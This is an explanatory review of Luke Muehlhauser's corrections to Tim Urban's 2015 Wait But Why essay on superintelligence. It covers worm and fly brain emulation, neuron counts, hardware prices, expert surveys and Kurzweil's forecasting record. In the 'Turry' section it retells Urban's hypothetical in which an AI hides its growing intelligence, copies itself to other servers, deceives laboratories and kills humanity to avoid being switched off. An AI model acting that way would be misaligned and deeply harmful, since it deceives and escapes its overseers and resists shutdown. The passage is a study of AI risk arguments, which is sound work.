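# Luke Muehlhauser's corrections to Wait But Why's "The AI Revolution" (2015)

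## What Tim Urban argued and how it was received

Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) is a two-part essay for general readers about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than the best human minds) and whether it would save humanity or wipe it out. Urban published it on Wait But Why, his blog of long explanatory posts with stick-figure drawings. Part 1, "The Road to Superintelligence", appeared on 22 January 2015, and Part 2, "Our Immortality or Extinction", later that month. On 20 May Luke Muehlhauser replied with a list of corrections. Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that researched how to make such AI safe. He agreed with Urban in general but disputed some details, including a few that much of the argument depends on.

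Urban came to the subject as an outsider. He had started the blog with Andrew Finn in 2013, according to a podcast interview with him (Y Combinator, 2018). By his own account, he was "highly skeptical" about dangerous AI until he began reading. A reader who posted an abridgement on Product Hunt gave the essay's length as 23,532 words.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Part 1, which Gizmodo Australia republished in full, starts with a thought experiment about history. If a man from 1750 were brought to 2015, the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as badly, he would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, and a hunter-gatherer from that time would have to go back more than 100,000 years. Urban concludes that the time it takes for the world to change beyond recognition keeps shrinking. His explanation comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argues in his "Law of Accelerating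 Returns" that advanced societies make progress faster because they are more advanced. Kurzweil estimates that the years from 2000 to 2014 produced as much progress as the whole 20th century, and that the 21st century will produce 1,000 times as much. Urban doesn't say how to measure a century's progress, so these figures are hard to test.

Urban expected readers to be skeptical and explained why. People extrapolate in straight lines from their own experience, but technologies grow in S-curves (slow, then fast, then level), so a few quiet years can hide a steep long-run trend. He thought 2008 to 2015 had been such a quiet stretch, and his guess that a new spurt "might be brewing right now" has held up well.

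He then sorts AI into three grades. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and was the only grade that existed in 2015. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match a human across all intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed the best humans in practically every field, a definition Urban borrows from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

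Urban argued that getting from ANI to AGI takes hardware and know-how. He cited Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second. China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer had already passed that, but it cost $390 million. For $1,000, a person could buy about a thousandth of the brain's capacity and, if the trend continued, all of it by 2025. Urban admitted that nobody knew what method would produce AGI, but he described several possibilities. Engineers might copy the brain, either loosely with artificial neural networks or exactly by scanning one and running a model of it on a computer (whole brain emulation). They might breed programs by simulated evolution. Or they might build a program whose main skills are AI research and rewriting its own code, which Urban thought could be the most promising method.

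The rest of the essay depends on that last idea. Suppose an AI at roughly human level has the goal of improving its own intelligence. It succeeds a little, the improved version is better at the task and makes a larger improvement, and so on. This is recursive self-improvement, and the rapid climb to ASI that might follow is an "intelligence explosion", a term the mathematician Irving John Good introduced in 1965. Urban adds two reasons to expect the climb to be quick. First, computers have physical advantages. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a 2015 processor ran ten million times faster, and copies of a machine can immediately load what it learns. Second, the gap between the dullest human and Einstein looks large to humans but is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would pass the top almost immediately. In his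 illustration, a machine reaches the understanding of a four-year-old, works out a unified theory of physics within the hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a person.

Urban's argument depends on whether an AI's ability to improve itself grows faster than the difficulty of each further improvement. This is the central question in the dispute about takeoff, the passage from AGI to ASI, but Urban gives the opposing view only one sentence. In Part 2, he notes that doubters think each further step is exponentially more difficult, which would cancel the acceleration, then writes "And so on" and moves to the next camp. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast takeoff most likely, and Urban bases his scenarios on that view.

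### The balance beam

Urban ends Part 1 by asking whether an ASI would be "a nice God". He begins Part 2, also published on Wait But Why (2015), by trying to convey how strange such a machine would be. He argues that its speed would matter less than the kind of thinking it could do. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not work out how to assemble an intricate model with custom tools, because it lacks the mental equipment. It cannot even grasp that humans built the skyscraper it is looking at. An ASI might be much further above humans than humans are above chimps.

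Urban then introduces the image that most readers seem to have remembered, a balance beam along which every species wobbles until it falls off into extinction, as 99.9% of species have so far. Bostrom calls extinction an "attractor state" because species tend to fall into it and none comes back. He thinks there is a second attractor on the other side of the beam, where a species has conquered mortality and chance and is safe for good. No species on Earth has yet been intelligent enough to fall off on that side. ASI would make it possible, and would also hit the beam so hard that humanity would probably fall off one side or the other. This leaves Urban with two questions, when this will happen and on which side humans will land. His answer to the first, about 2060, combines an expert survey with his own guess.

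For the second, he maps expert opinion, reporting that over three quarters of the experts fell into two groups. This figure counts the people he happened to read, as he sorted them, and a reader could easily mistake it for a poll result. The group he calls "Confident Corner", with Kurzweil as his guide to it, is sure that things will go well: an ASI would fix the climate, end hunger, cure disease and reverse ageing, and humans would gradually merge with their machines. The group he calls "Anxious Avenue", which includes Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, finds both a very good and a very bad outcome plausible and fears that developers are rushing. Urban was surprised that the two groups mostly agreed about what an ASI could do, though they differed about whether humans would survive its arrival.

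### Turry

Urban illustrates what the anxious group fears with a story about Turry, a machine built by a 15-person startup called Robotica. Turry has an arm that writes "We love our customers" on cards in convincing handwriting. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as fast as it can, and to keep getting better at it. It gets better at writing notes and at improving itself. When it asks for samples of casual English, the engineers, worried about competitors, break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, every human is dead. Turry then turns the Earth into paper, pens and solar panels, and sends out probes to do the same elsewhere.

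Urban then explains that Turry had already become superintelligent and had hidden this because alarmed humans would have got in the way. It used its hour online to copy parts of its code to other servers and to trick laboratories into making the first of the tiny self-replicating machines that later released the poison gas. Turry never hated anybody. Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a handwriting machine would not give up handwriting just because it became brilliant. Almost any goal also brings the same intermediate ("instrumental") goals, such as staying switched on and getting resources. Humans threatened the first of these because they could switch Turry off, and their atoms were a useful resource. Urban thinks kinder-sounding goals don't solve the problem, because an ASI with the goal of making people happy might wire electrodes into the pleasure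 centres of their brains.

A reader can reject the nanobots, and even the overnight takeoff, and still accept the story's point about instrumental goals. That point is much harder to accept for AI systems that don't pursue one fixed goal. The story is also in some tension with an earlier passage in the same post, where Urban writes that "there is no way to know what ASI will do" and that anyone who pretends otherwise has not understood the idea. He could answer that he is predicting only the pressures on such a machine and not its methods, but he describes the methods very confidently.

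Much of this framing comes from what Urban read. At the end of Part 2 he recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the most rigorous book on the dangers, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* as the best overview, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as controversial but fun. He took the accelerating curves and the immortality from Kurzweil, and the attractor states, the takeoff speeds and the stages of Turry's plot from Bostrom. All three writers assume that superintelligence is coming and would change everything, so a summary of their views was likely to present a choice between paradise and extinction. Urban's longer reading list includes sceptics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but he gives them only a few lines in total in the text.

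### Reception

The essay spread quickly. Part 1 had about 22,000 shares on social media by the day Part 2 came out. The blogger Jason Kottke linked to both parts on 4 February, and in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015) he quoted the intelligence explosion passage at length, including the machine that becomes 170,000 times more intelligent than a person. Among effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, one early reader predicted that the essay would be the go-to popular introduction to AI risk for years. Another, who had thought superintelligence unlikely, now suspected it was quite likely and wanted to know how much others trusted the expert polls.

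Guan (2015), in a notice for the Future of Life Institute titled *Wait But Why*, called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson". Urban had mentioned in a footnote that Elon Musk had just given the institute $10 million. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, so the praise came from people who already accepted Urban's conclusion. The praise is better evidence that specialists found the summary usable than that the summary was right.

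Some readers were critical. On the community site MetaFilter, in the thread *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), one commenter complained about the prose, writing "too incoherent, didn't read" and pasting in a machine-made summary 99% shorter than the original. A reader on Boing Boing's forum made a more substantive objection in the discussion of *"The Road to Superintelligence," meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*. Turry has a desire that anyone can understand, but this reader thought superintelligent machines would more likely have no desires at all, like a laptop, or desires that humans could not fathom.

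Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (June 2016) recommended the essay and repeated its either-or framing, describing the most likely outcomes as "startlingly binary: extinction or immortality". In a later talk at the Wharton business school, Urban again warned that people were heading toward very capable AI without thinking enough about the consequences. Knowledge at Wharton, which reported the talk, counted Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. The school's Lauder Institute summed up his view, which is also the moral of his Turry story, as that a superhuman AI won't take over the world, "But we might get in its way." BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded Part 1 of Urban's *The AI Revolution* among its readings, so the essay has also been used in teaching, though this doesn't show how many people it drew into the field.

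### Muehlhauser's reply

The most detailed criticism came from Muehlhauser (2015), who agreed with Urban's posts "in general" and guessed that they were already among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. His *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* quotes 30 passages, 16 from Part 1 and 14 from Part 2, with a short reaction under each. Some reactions are a few words long. Some add a qualification that Urban could have accepted without changing his argument, and Muehlhauser called a number of them "fairly nit-picky". In one, he thanks Urban for explaining that nobody serious is worried about AI turning evil as it does in films, because he is tired of clearing up that confusion himself. He ends with the point he thought most important, his doubt that developers could build a powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards.

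Muehlhauser wrote as part of MIRI, and his reply ends by appealing to gifted mathematicians and computer scientists to work there. His corrections therefore come from within what Urban calls Anxious Avenue, the camp worried about superintelligence. He notes that most AI scientists would probably dismiss Kurzweil's visions outright, but he doesn't argue their case, and he accepts that superintelligence could bring either radical benefits or extinction.

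Readers of the reply mostly defended Urban. Rob Miles commented the next day that the essay "got much closer than almost anything" else he had seen for that audience, and hoped Urban would revise it to include the corrections. Paul Torek accepted all of Muehlhauser's points but repeated that most readers would find nothing better on the internet. Lyle Cantor was less satisfied with the essay and linked to an introduction to AI risk that it had prompted him to write.

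Muehlhauser objected to a sentence in Part 2 that began "Due to something called cognitive biases" and went on to say that people struggle to believe in things before they see proof. He wrote that there are dozens of cognitive biases, so this was about as informative as "due to something called psychology". He suggested that Urban meant the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, or perhaps the absurdity heuristic, which means dismissing whatever sounds outlandish. The sentence on Wait But Why now begins "Humans have a hard time believing" and names neither heuristic. Urban gives no reason for the change, and he may have made it without seeing Muehlhauser's reply.

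Urban revised the post for at least one expert. He had written about "gray goo", the old fear that self-replicating nanobots might eat all life on Earth. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler emailed him after publication to say that the scenario belongs with zombie stories, and Urban added a note about this to the passage. But Part 2 still makes the bigger claims that Muehlhauser disputed. It says that Turry began as a friendly AI and then "turned Unfriendly", that Kurzweil's predictions have "a pretty good record" of coming true, and that Kurzweil expects humanity to master nanotechnology by the 2020s.

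## Corrections that measurement can check

Urban wrote in Part 1 that researchers had "just recently been able to emulate a 1mm-long flatworm brain". Muehlhauser's shortest correction was his reply to this, "No we haven't", and he gave no reasons for it. In 2020 a reader who thought the video of the worm looked convincing asked for reasons in the comments, but got no answer. Muehlhauser was right, and Urban's claim would still be wrong today.

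### The worm in the Lego robot

The animal is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm. Wait But Why calls it a flatworm, an error Muehlhauser did not correct. The worm has 302 neurons (300 by some recent counts), and in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between them, called the connectome. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, a founder of the open-source project OpenWorm, used a simplified version of this map, which OpenWorm calls a "connectome engine", to control a small robot built from a Lego Mindstorms kit. The robot's sensors set off simulated sensory neurons, and activity spread through the simulated network and drove the motors. Smithsonian Magazine reported that a touch on the nose stopped the robot and a signal from its food sensor sent it forward, although nobody had programmed either response. In a chapter of O'Reilly Media's *BioCoder #5* (2014), the builders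 asked whether wiring alone can produce behaviour and answered with "a resounding yes, at least for simpler animals".

Other outlets went further and reported that scientists had uploaded a worm. A blog post from that time, *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms*, explains what was missing. In the simplest model of a neuron, the cell fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ. Each x is 1 if a neighbouring neuron is firing and 0 if it isn't, each w is the strength of the connection from that neuron, and θ is the cell's threshold. A connectome shows which connections exist, but not their strengths or the cells' thresholds, and nobody knew how to measure those in a real worm. Busbice had apparently set every strength to +1 or −1. The strengths also never changed, so the robot couldn't learn, whereas real worms can learn that a certain temperature means food. The firing rule is also doubtful for this animal, since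 most of its neurons probably don't fire in sharp spikes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, two terms that press reports tend to confuse. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. By this standard the Lego robot was a crude simulation. The 2014 post proposed a fair test for emulation, which nobody has passed. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scan both groups, and check whether the simulated worms differ as the living ones did.

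In Gizmodo Australia's reprint, the sentence reads "we've not yet just recently been able to emulate" the brain, which makes no sense. Urban may have first written "not yet", which was correct, then changed it after hearing about the robot, and the reprint may have combined the two versions. A typing error could also have produced the same words.

### Worms and flies since 2015

Worm simulation has a long record of missed forecasts. In 2011 David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. He gave up his project in 2012, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* still called the problem open in 2025. The best recent model couples the worm's neurons to a simulated body and surroundings, so that movement changes what the worm senses. According to *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models,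 it reproduces the zigzag path that real worms take towards something attractive. This is an advance on OpenWorm, where signals ran only from the neurons to the body, but the model covers a small part of what a worm does.

Above all, modellers lack data from living worms. Zanichelli and colleagues found that researchers had recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. One team stimulated neurons one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, because some chemicals travel outside the synapses. The Transmitter's essay *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that the wiring, molecular and activity data come from different worms, which makes them hard to combine.

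Research on the fruit fly has moved faster. In October 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an entire adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from it with very few assumptions. They gave every neuron the same settings and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the proboscis also fired, as they do in a real fly. So wiring alone tells us more about function than a sceptic of the Lego robot might have guessed.

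The worm story repeated itself in March 2026, when the head of Eon Systems, the startup where Shiu now works, announced on X that "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The company's video shows a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds beside a flickering brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026), in *No, We Haven’t Uploaded a Fly Yet*, described each step of the simulation. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's model, the model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software converts the activity of a few hand-picked output neurons into commands such as "turn left". Ready-made walking controllers then move the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the legs, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when it met dust and feed when it met sugar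 would have produced much the same video.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed by experiment, in *The digital sphinx*, that a realistic gait is no evidence that the brain behind it is right. They connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The hybrid walked like a fly, but they called it "biologically meaningless". Shiu himself told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

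A newer map of a male fly includes the nerve cord, and within days of its release in September 2026 hobbyists were using it to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations don't show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber was overtrained on a single track and makes little use of what it sees. In some other projects, the program trained on top of the connectome was so flexible that the wiring hardly mattered. He wrote that getting the whole loop to work was still a research problem. A paper from the following month, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), takes up that problem without the training that made the sphinx walk. Success would answer one objection to Eon's fly, but it wouldn't supply the missing biology.

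### What holds brain emulation back

In Urban's argument, the worm was the first step of an exponential climb, followed by an ant and then a mouse. Muehlhauser replied that computing power probably wouldn't be the limit, and that scanning and knowledge of the brain were likely to lag far behind it.

The worm is a clean test of this because computers have been able to handle its 302 neurons for decades and its wiring map is 40 years old, yet there is still no emulation. The situation is similar for larger animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 calculations per second, which a single top-end AI chip can deliver. It also needs one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds, so hardware is a problem at that scale. But they call the shortage of data the more fundamental problem.

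Muehlhauser's reply treats scanning and neuroscience together, but they have since advanced at different speeds. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost over $8 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes newer methods, which swell the tissue and label neurons with protein barcodes, that might map a whole mouse brain in five years for $100 million. Measuring what the neurons do is much harder, because the animal must be alive and light reaches less than a millimetre into tissue. Researchers may well map a whole mouse brain long before they can simulate one.

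Urban also repeated "optimistic estimates" that scientists could reverse-engineer the human brain by 2030. Muehlhauser suspected that "approximately zero neuroscientists" believed this. He had no survey to support that, and at least one prominent neuroscientist, Henry Markram, was optimistic. In 2013 Markram had secured about €1 billion from the European Union to simulate the human brain, a plan that many colleagues thought unrealistic and that fell well short of its goal. Still, Muehlhauser's doubt about the date looks justified. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation of a human brain "a few decades away", and the largest piece of human cortex mapped in full detail so far is about a cubic millimetre.

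### Counting neurons

Urban gave the human brain 100 billion neurons, and Muehlhauser offered "a more precise estimate" of 86 billion. The difference doesn't affect Urban's argument. The lower figure comes from a 2009 study in which researchers dissolved brain tissue from four men into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted a sample. The four brains varied by about 8 billion neurons either way, so 100 billion isn't far outside the range. The lower figure is still the better one, and Quanta Magazine (2025) uses it without comment, but the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely argued in 2025 that the evidence is too thin to quote it as an established fact.

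Muehlhauser's other correction about neurons is weaker. Urban had called the human brain "the most complex object in the known universe", and Muehlhauser answered "Well, not really", because an African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons. He is right about the total, for which the standard estimate is 257 billion. However, about 98% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The human cerebral cortex, the part most involved in reasoning and planning, has roughly 16 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as the elephant's, which has about 5.6 billion. A pilot whale would have been a better example, since one study found about 37 billion neurons in its cortex.

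Even the whale wouldn't prove the point, because a neuron count doesn't measure complexity. A reader of Muehlhauser's reply objected in 2019 that humans reason in far more complex ways than elephants do. The worm is another reason for doubt, since it has less than a hundred-millionth as many neurons as a human, yet its synapses contain about half as many kinds of receiving-side protein as a mammal's. Muehlhauser could fairly have called Urban's superlative unsupported, because there is no agreed measure to base it on, but he didn't show that it was false.

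### What $1,000 buys

Urban wrote that hardware "definitely needs" to match the brain's raw capacity before AGI is possible. Muehlhauser pointed out that this isn't true in principle. A plane doesn't work much like a bird, and a well-designed AGI might need far less computing power than a brain, since evolution produces poor designs. More power lets engineers use a less efficient design. He also suggested a second measure, TEPS (traversed edges per second), which counts how fast a computer can follow links in a network and so depends heavily on moving data. Later experience supports this suggestion, since memory and the connections between chips now limit large brain simulations more than arithmetic does.

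Muehlhauser did not mention a mistake in Urban's arithmetic. Urban wrote that $1,000 bought about 10^13 calculations per second in 2015 and that computing power doubles about every two years, yet he expected $1,000 to buy the brain's full 10^16 by 2025. Doubling every two years gives five doublings in ten years, a factor of 32, which brings the total to about 3 × 10^14. A thousandfold gain in that time needs ten doublings, one every year. Urban's history does show that faster pace, from a trillionth of human level in 1985 to a billionth in 1995 and so on, so he was extending Kurzweil's curve while quoting a rule that contradicts it. At the rate he quoted, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2035.

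Actual prices fell more slowly than either. Nvidia's Titan X graphics card cost $999 in 2015 and performed between 6 and 7 trillion calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 and performs about 105 trillion. That is roughly an eightfold gain per dollar, or three doublings in ten years. AI programs can often use much less precise arithmetic, with 4 bits per number, and the newer card is far faster at that.

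| Basis | Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Urban's forecast | 10^16 |
| Doubling every two years from 2015 | 3 × 10^14 |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit arithmetic | 5 × 10^13 |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's best case | 1.7 × 10^15 |

Kurzweil never tied a "calculation" to a particular precision, so the last two rows are both defensible readings. The forecast missed by a factor of about 200 on the first and about six on the second. These are list prices for the card alone. AI still advanced quickly, because companies ran it in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Rapid progress therefore didn't require cheap brain-level hardware, but this doesn't show whether an AGI could run on less computing power than a brain has.

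### Go, dogs and translation

Urban defined narrow AI as matching or beating humans at a specific task. Muehlhauser said that this was only the goal of narrow AI, and that computers couldn't yet beat people at the board game Go, "but they will soon". Five months later, in October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Many experts had thought this was a decade away, so Muehlhauser deserves credit for the forecast. However, in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program using a trick that another program had discovered.

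Muehlhauser did worse on translation. Urban had listed it, with calculus and financial strategy, among the hard things that are "mind-numbingly easy for a computer", and had called seeing and moving "insanely hard" for one. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for computers, and vice versa. Muehlhauser replied that billions of dollars hadn't produced a system as good as a mid-level human translator, and that he expected this to stay true "for at least another 10 years", until at least May 2025.

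He was right about 2015. But in 2018, at the annual evaluation run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), judges rated an English–Czech system from Charles University in Prague above the professional human translation of the same news articles. Critics answered that judges who saw sentences one at a time missed errors that show up across a whole document, a serious objection to the early claims of parity. Large language models then improved the translation of whole documents too. WMT's organisers called their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, and the title of the 2025 findings urged the field to stop using easy test sets, which would be odd advice if the systems couldn't match an average professional. For everyday text in widely used languages, the forecast failed, probably years early. It held up better for literature and for languages with little written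 material online. Muehlhauser never said which kind of text or language he meant, but the plain reading of "mid-level" counts against him.

Muehlhauser also missed an error in the same passage. Urban wrote that it is "spectacularly difficult" to build a program that can tell a dog from a cat. A year earlier, the winner of a public competition on that task had scored nearly 99%.

### Whether progress is speeding up

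Urban claimed that the world advanced faster between 1985 and 2015 than in the 30 years before. Muehlhauser replied that this is "heavily debated" and depends on the field, since it might be true of information technology but not of energy or transport. He named several writers, including the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, who think innovation in general has slowed.

The usual economic measure of technological progress supports those who doubt that it is accelerating. Economists often use total factor productivity, the part of economic growth left over after counting extra workers, skills and machines, as a rough gauge of such progress. By Gordon's figures, it grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970, but by only 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% in the decade to 2004 and 0.4% in the decade after that. Defenders of acceleration point out that it is a poor gauge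 of free digital services. Even in computing, where progress has been steady, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that each doubling of chip density takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Urban's unit of progress was the amount of change that would shock a time traveller to death, which nobody can measure. He thought that, if Kurzweil was right, that much change might happen again by 2030. Muehlhauser added that most of the essay doesn't depend on who is right in this debate. He was correct, because an intelligence explosion requires AI research to speed up but could happen even if planes and power stations hardly change.

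## Corrections about surveys and forecasts

Urban took his dates for AGI and ASI mainly from experts and partly from hardware trends. He described his main source as a 2013 survey of "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the survey from Oxford and published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people and 170 answered, so "hundreds" fits the number invited better than the number who replied. Two of the four groups surveyed had no connection to a conference.

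### Who answered

PT-AI consisted of people who attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom did no technical work. The AGI group came from two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 consisted of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

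Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), assuming no disaster interrupted science. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They also asked how likely ASI was within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% | ASI within 2 years | ASI within 30 years |
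| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

In a footnote, Urban spells out HLMI as "Human-Level Machine Intelligence" and equates it with AGI. Müller and Bostrom had deliberately avoided the phrase "human-level". A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical worker could still fall short of AGI in Urban's sense, so the 2040 date he gives for AGI is for something easier to achieve. Muehlhauser missed this mistake and also wrote "AGI".

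Muehlhauser did correct the date. He wrote that Urban's 2040 came from combining several surveys, including some of people who were mostly not AI scientists, and that Urban should have used TOP100's 2050. He was right to distrust the combined figure, but he blamed the wrong people for it. PT-AI had the fewest technical researchers, and its median of 2048 is close to TOP100's. The early date comes from the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Most of its members did technical work, but they had chosen to attend conferences about building general intelligence and were likely to think it feasible. 46% of them expected whole brain emulation to be among the main contributors to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did. Urban's second survey, by the author James Barrat, has the same weakness. Barrat asked people at another AGI conference, where 42% expected AGI by 2030, and Urban treated the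 result as confirmation.

TOP100 is a better sample, but not a very good one. Only 29 of the 100 researchers answered, and the other 71 could have moved the median almost anywhere. The group was also older than the average academic, and being highly cited for past research doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the missing researchers to reply and got two more answers, both with earlier dates, but two are too few to draw conclusions from. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

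Muehlhauser added that 2050 was not "a big difference". He gave no reason, but TOP100's 10% and 90% dates are 46 years apart, so a ten-year shift in the 50% date is small by comparison.

### How Urban got to 2060

Müller and Bostrom never asked for the date of ASI, so Urban worked one out. From the medians of 10% within 2 years and 75% within 30, he guessed that the typical expert would have put the halfway point at 20 years. He added this to 2040 and got 2060. A straight line between the two answers gives almost the same delay:

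2 + 28 × (50 − 10) / (75 − 10) ≈ 19 years

The straight line is itself an assumption, since the two answers fit any halfway point between 2 and 30 years.

Adding the two numbers is a more serious problem, because medians, unlike averages, can't simply be added. If three experts expect AGI in 20, 25 and 60 years, and ASI 50, 5 and 20 years after that, the median waits are 25 and 20 years, as in Urban's sum, which gives 45. But the experts' own totals are 70, 30 and 80 years, so the median expert expects ASI in 70 years. The problem also arises within a single person's forecast. If each wait has a constant chance of ending each year, and the medians are 25 and 20 years, the median total wait is about 54 years, which would be 2069. Urban called his delay a ballpark figure, but later in the post he wrote that "The median expert put that moment at 2060", though no expert had given that date.

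Muehlhauser did not challenge Urban's calculation. If he had repeated it with TOP100's answers, his ten-year correction would have doubled. That group gave a median chance of 50% for ASI within 30 years of HLMI, so he could have added 30 to 2050 and reached 2080 without guessing a halfway point. This sum also adds medians, so it is no more reliable than Urban's. But it shows that the choice of group matters more for ASI, the essay's subject, than for AGI.

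He did comment on Urban's remark that many thinkers expect a very quick move from AGI to ASI, writing that this was true but "still a minority position". The survey supports him. Even the AGI group gave only a 15% chance of ASI within two years of AGI, and two years is too slow to count as a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were still divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might come.

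### Kurzweil's record

Urban wrote that Kurzweil had "a pretty good record" and linked to an article that put his accuracy at 86%. Muehlhauser pointed out that this was Kurzweil's own assessment, published in 2010. Kurzweil counted 127 of 147 predictions as right, including 12 that were off by a year or two. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes another, even more favourable self-assessment, in which he judged 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct.

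Independent graders were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of his predictions for 2019 in the same way and found more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality, which he had expected to be fully convincing to the touch by 2019.

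In *futurist predictions*, Luu (2022) gave a score of 7% to the Wikipedia list that a later article had cited for the 86% figure. Part of the gap between 42% and 7% must come from differences in which predictions were graded and how strictly. The score also depends on how a grader divides up a prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys but that local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got a point for predicting that local roads would stay the same.

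Muehlhauser gave Kurzweil credit for daring to write down so many specific forecasts. His "own vague guess" was that the record was "actually pretty impressive", though less so than Kurzweil believed. He thought nobody could say how it compared with other futurists' records, because they hadn't left enough forecasts to grade. Luu has since attempted a comparison, and scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%. By those scores Kurzweil is fairly typical of futurists, and Muehlhauser's guess looks too generous. However, Kurzweil's most important forecast may turn out better than his average. In 2015 he expected AGI by 2029. Many people thought that was absurdly early, and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had bet $20,000 against it. Some heads of AI laboratories now expect AGI around then.

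### Nanotechnology and the critics

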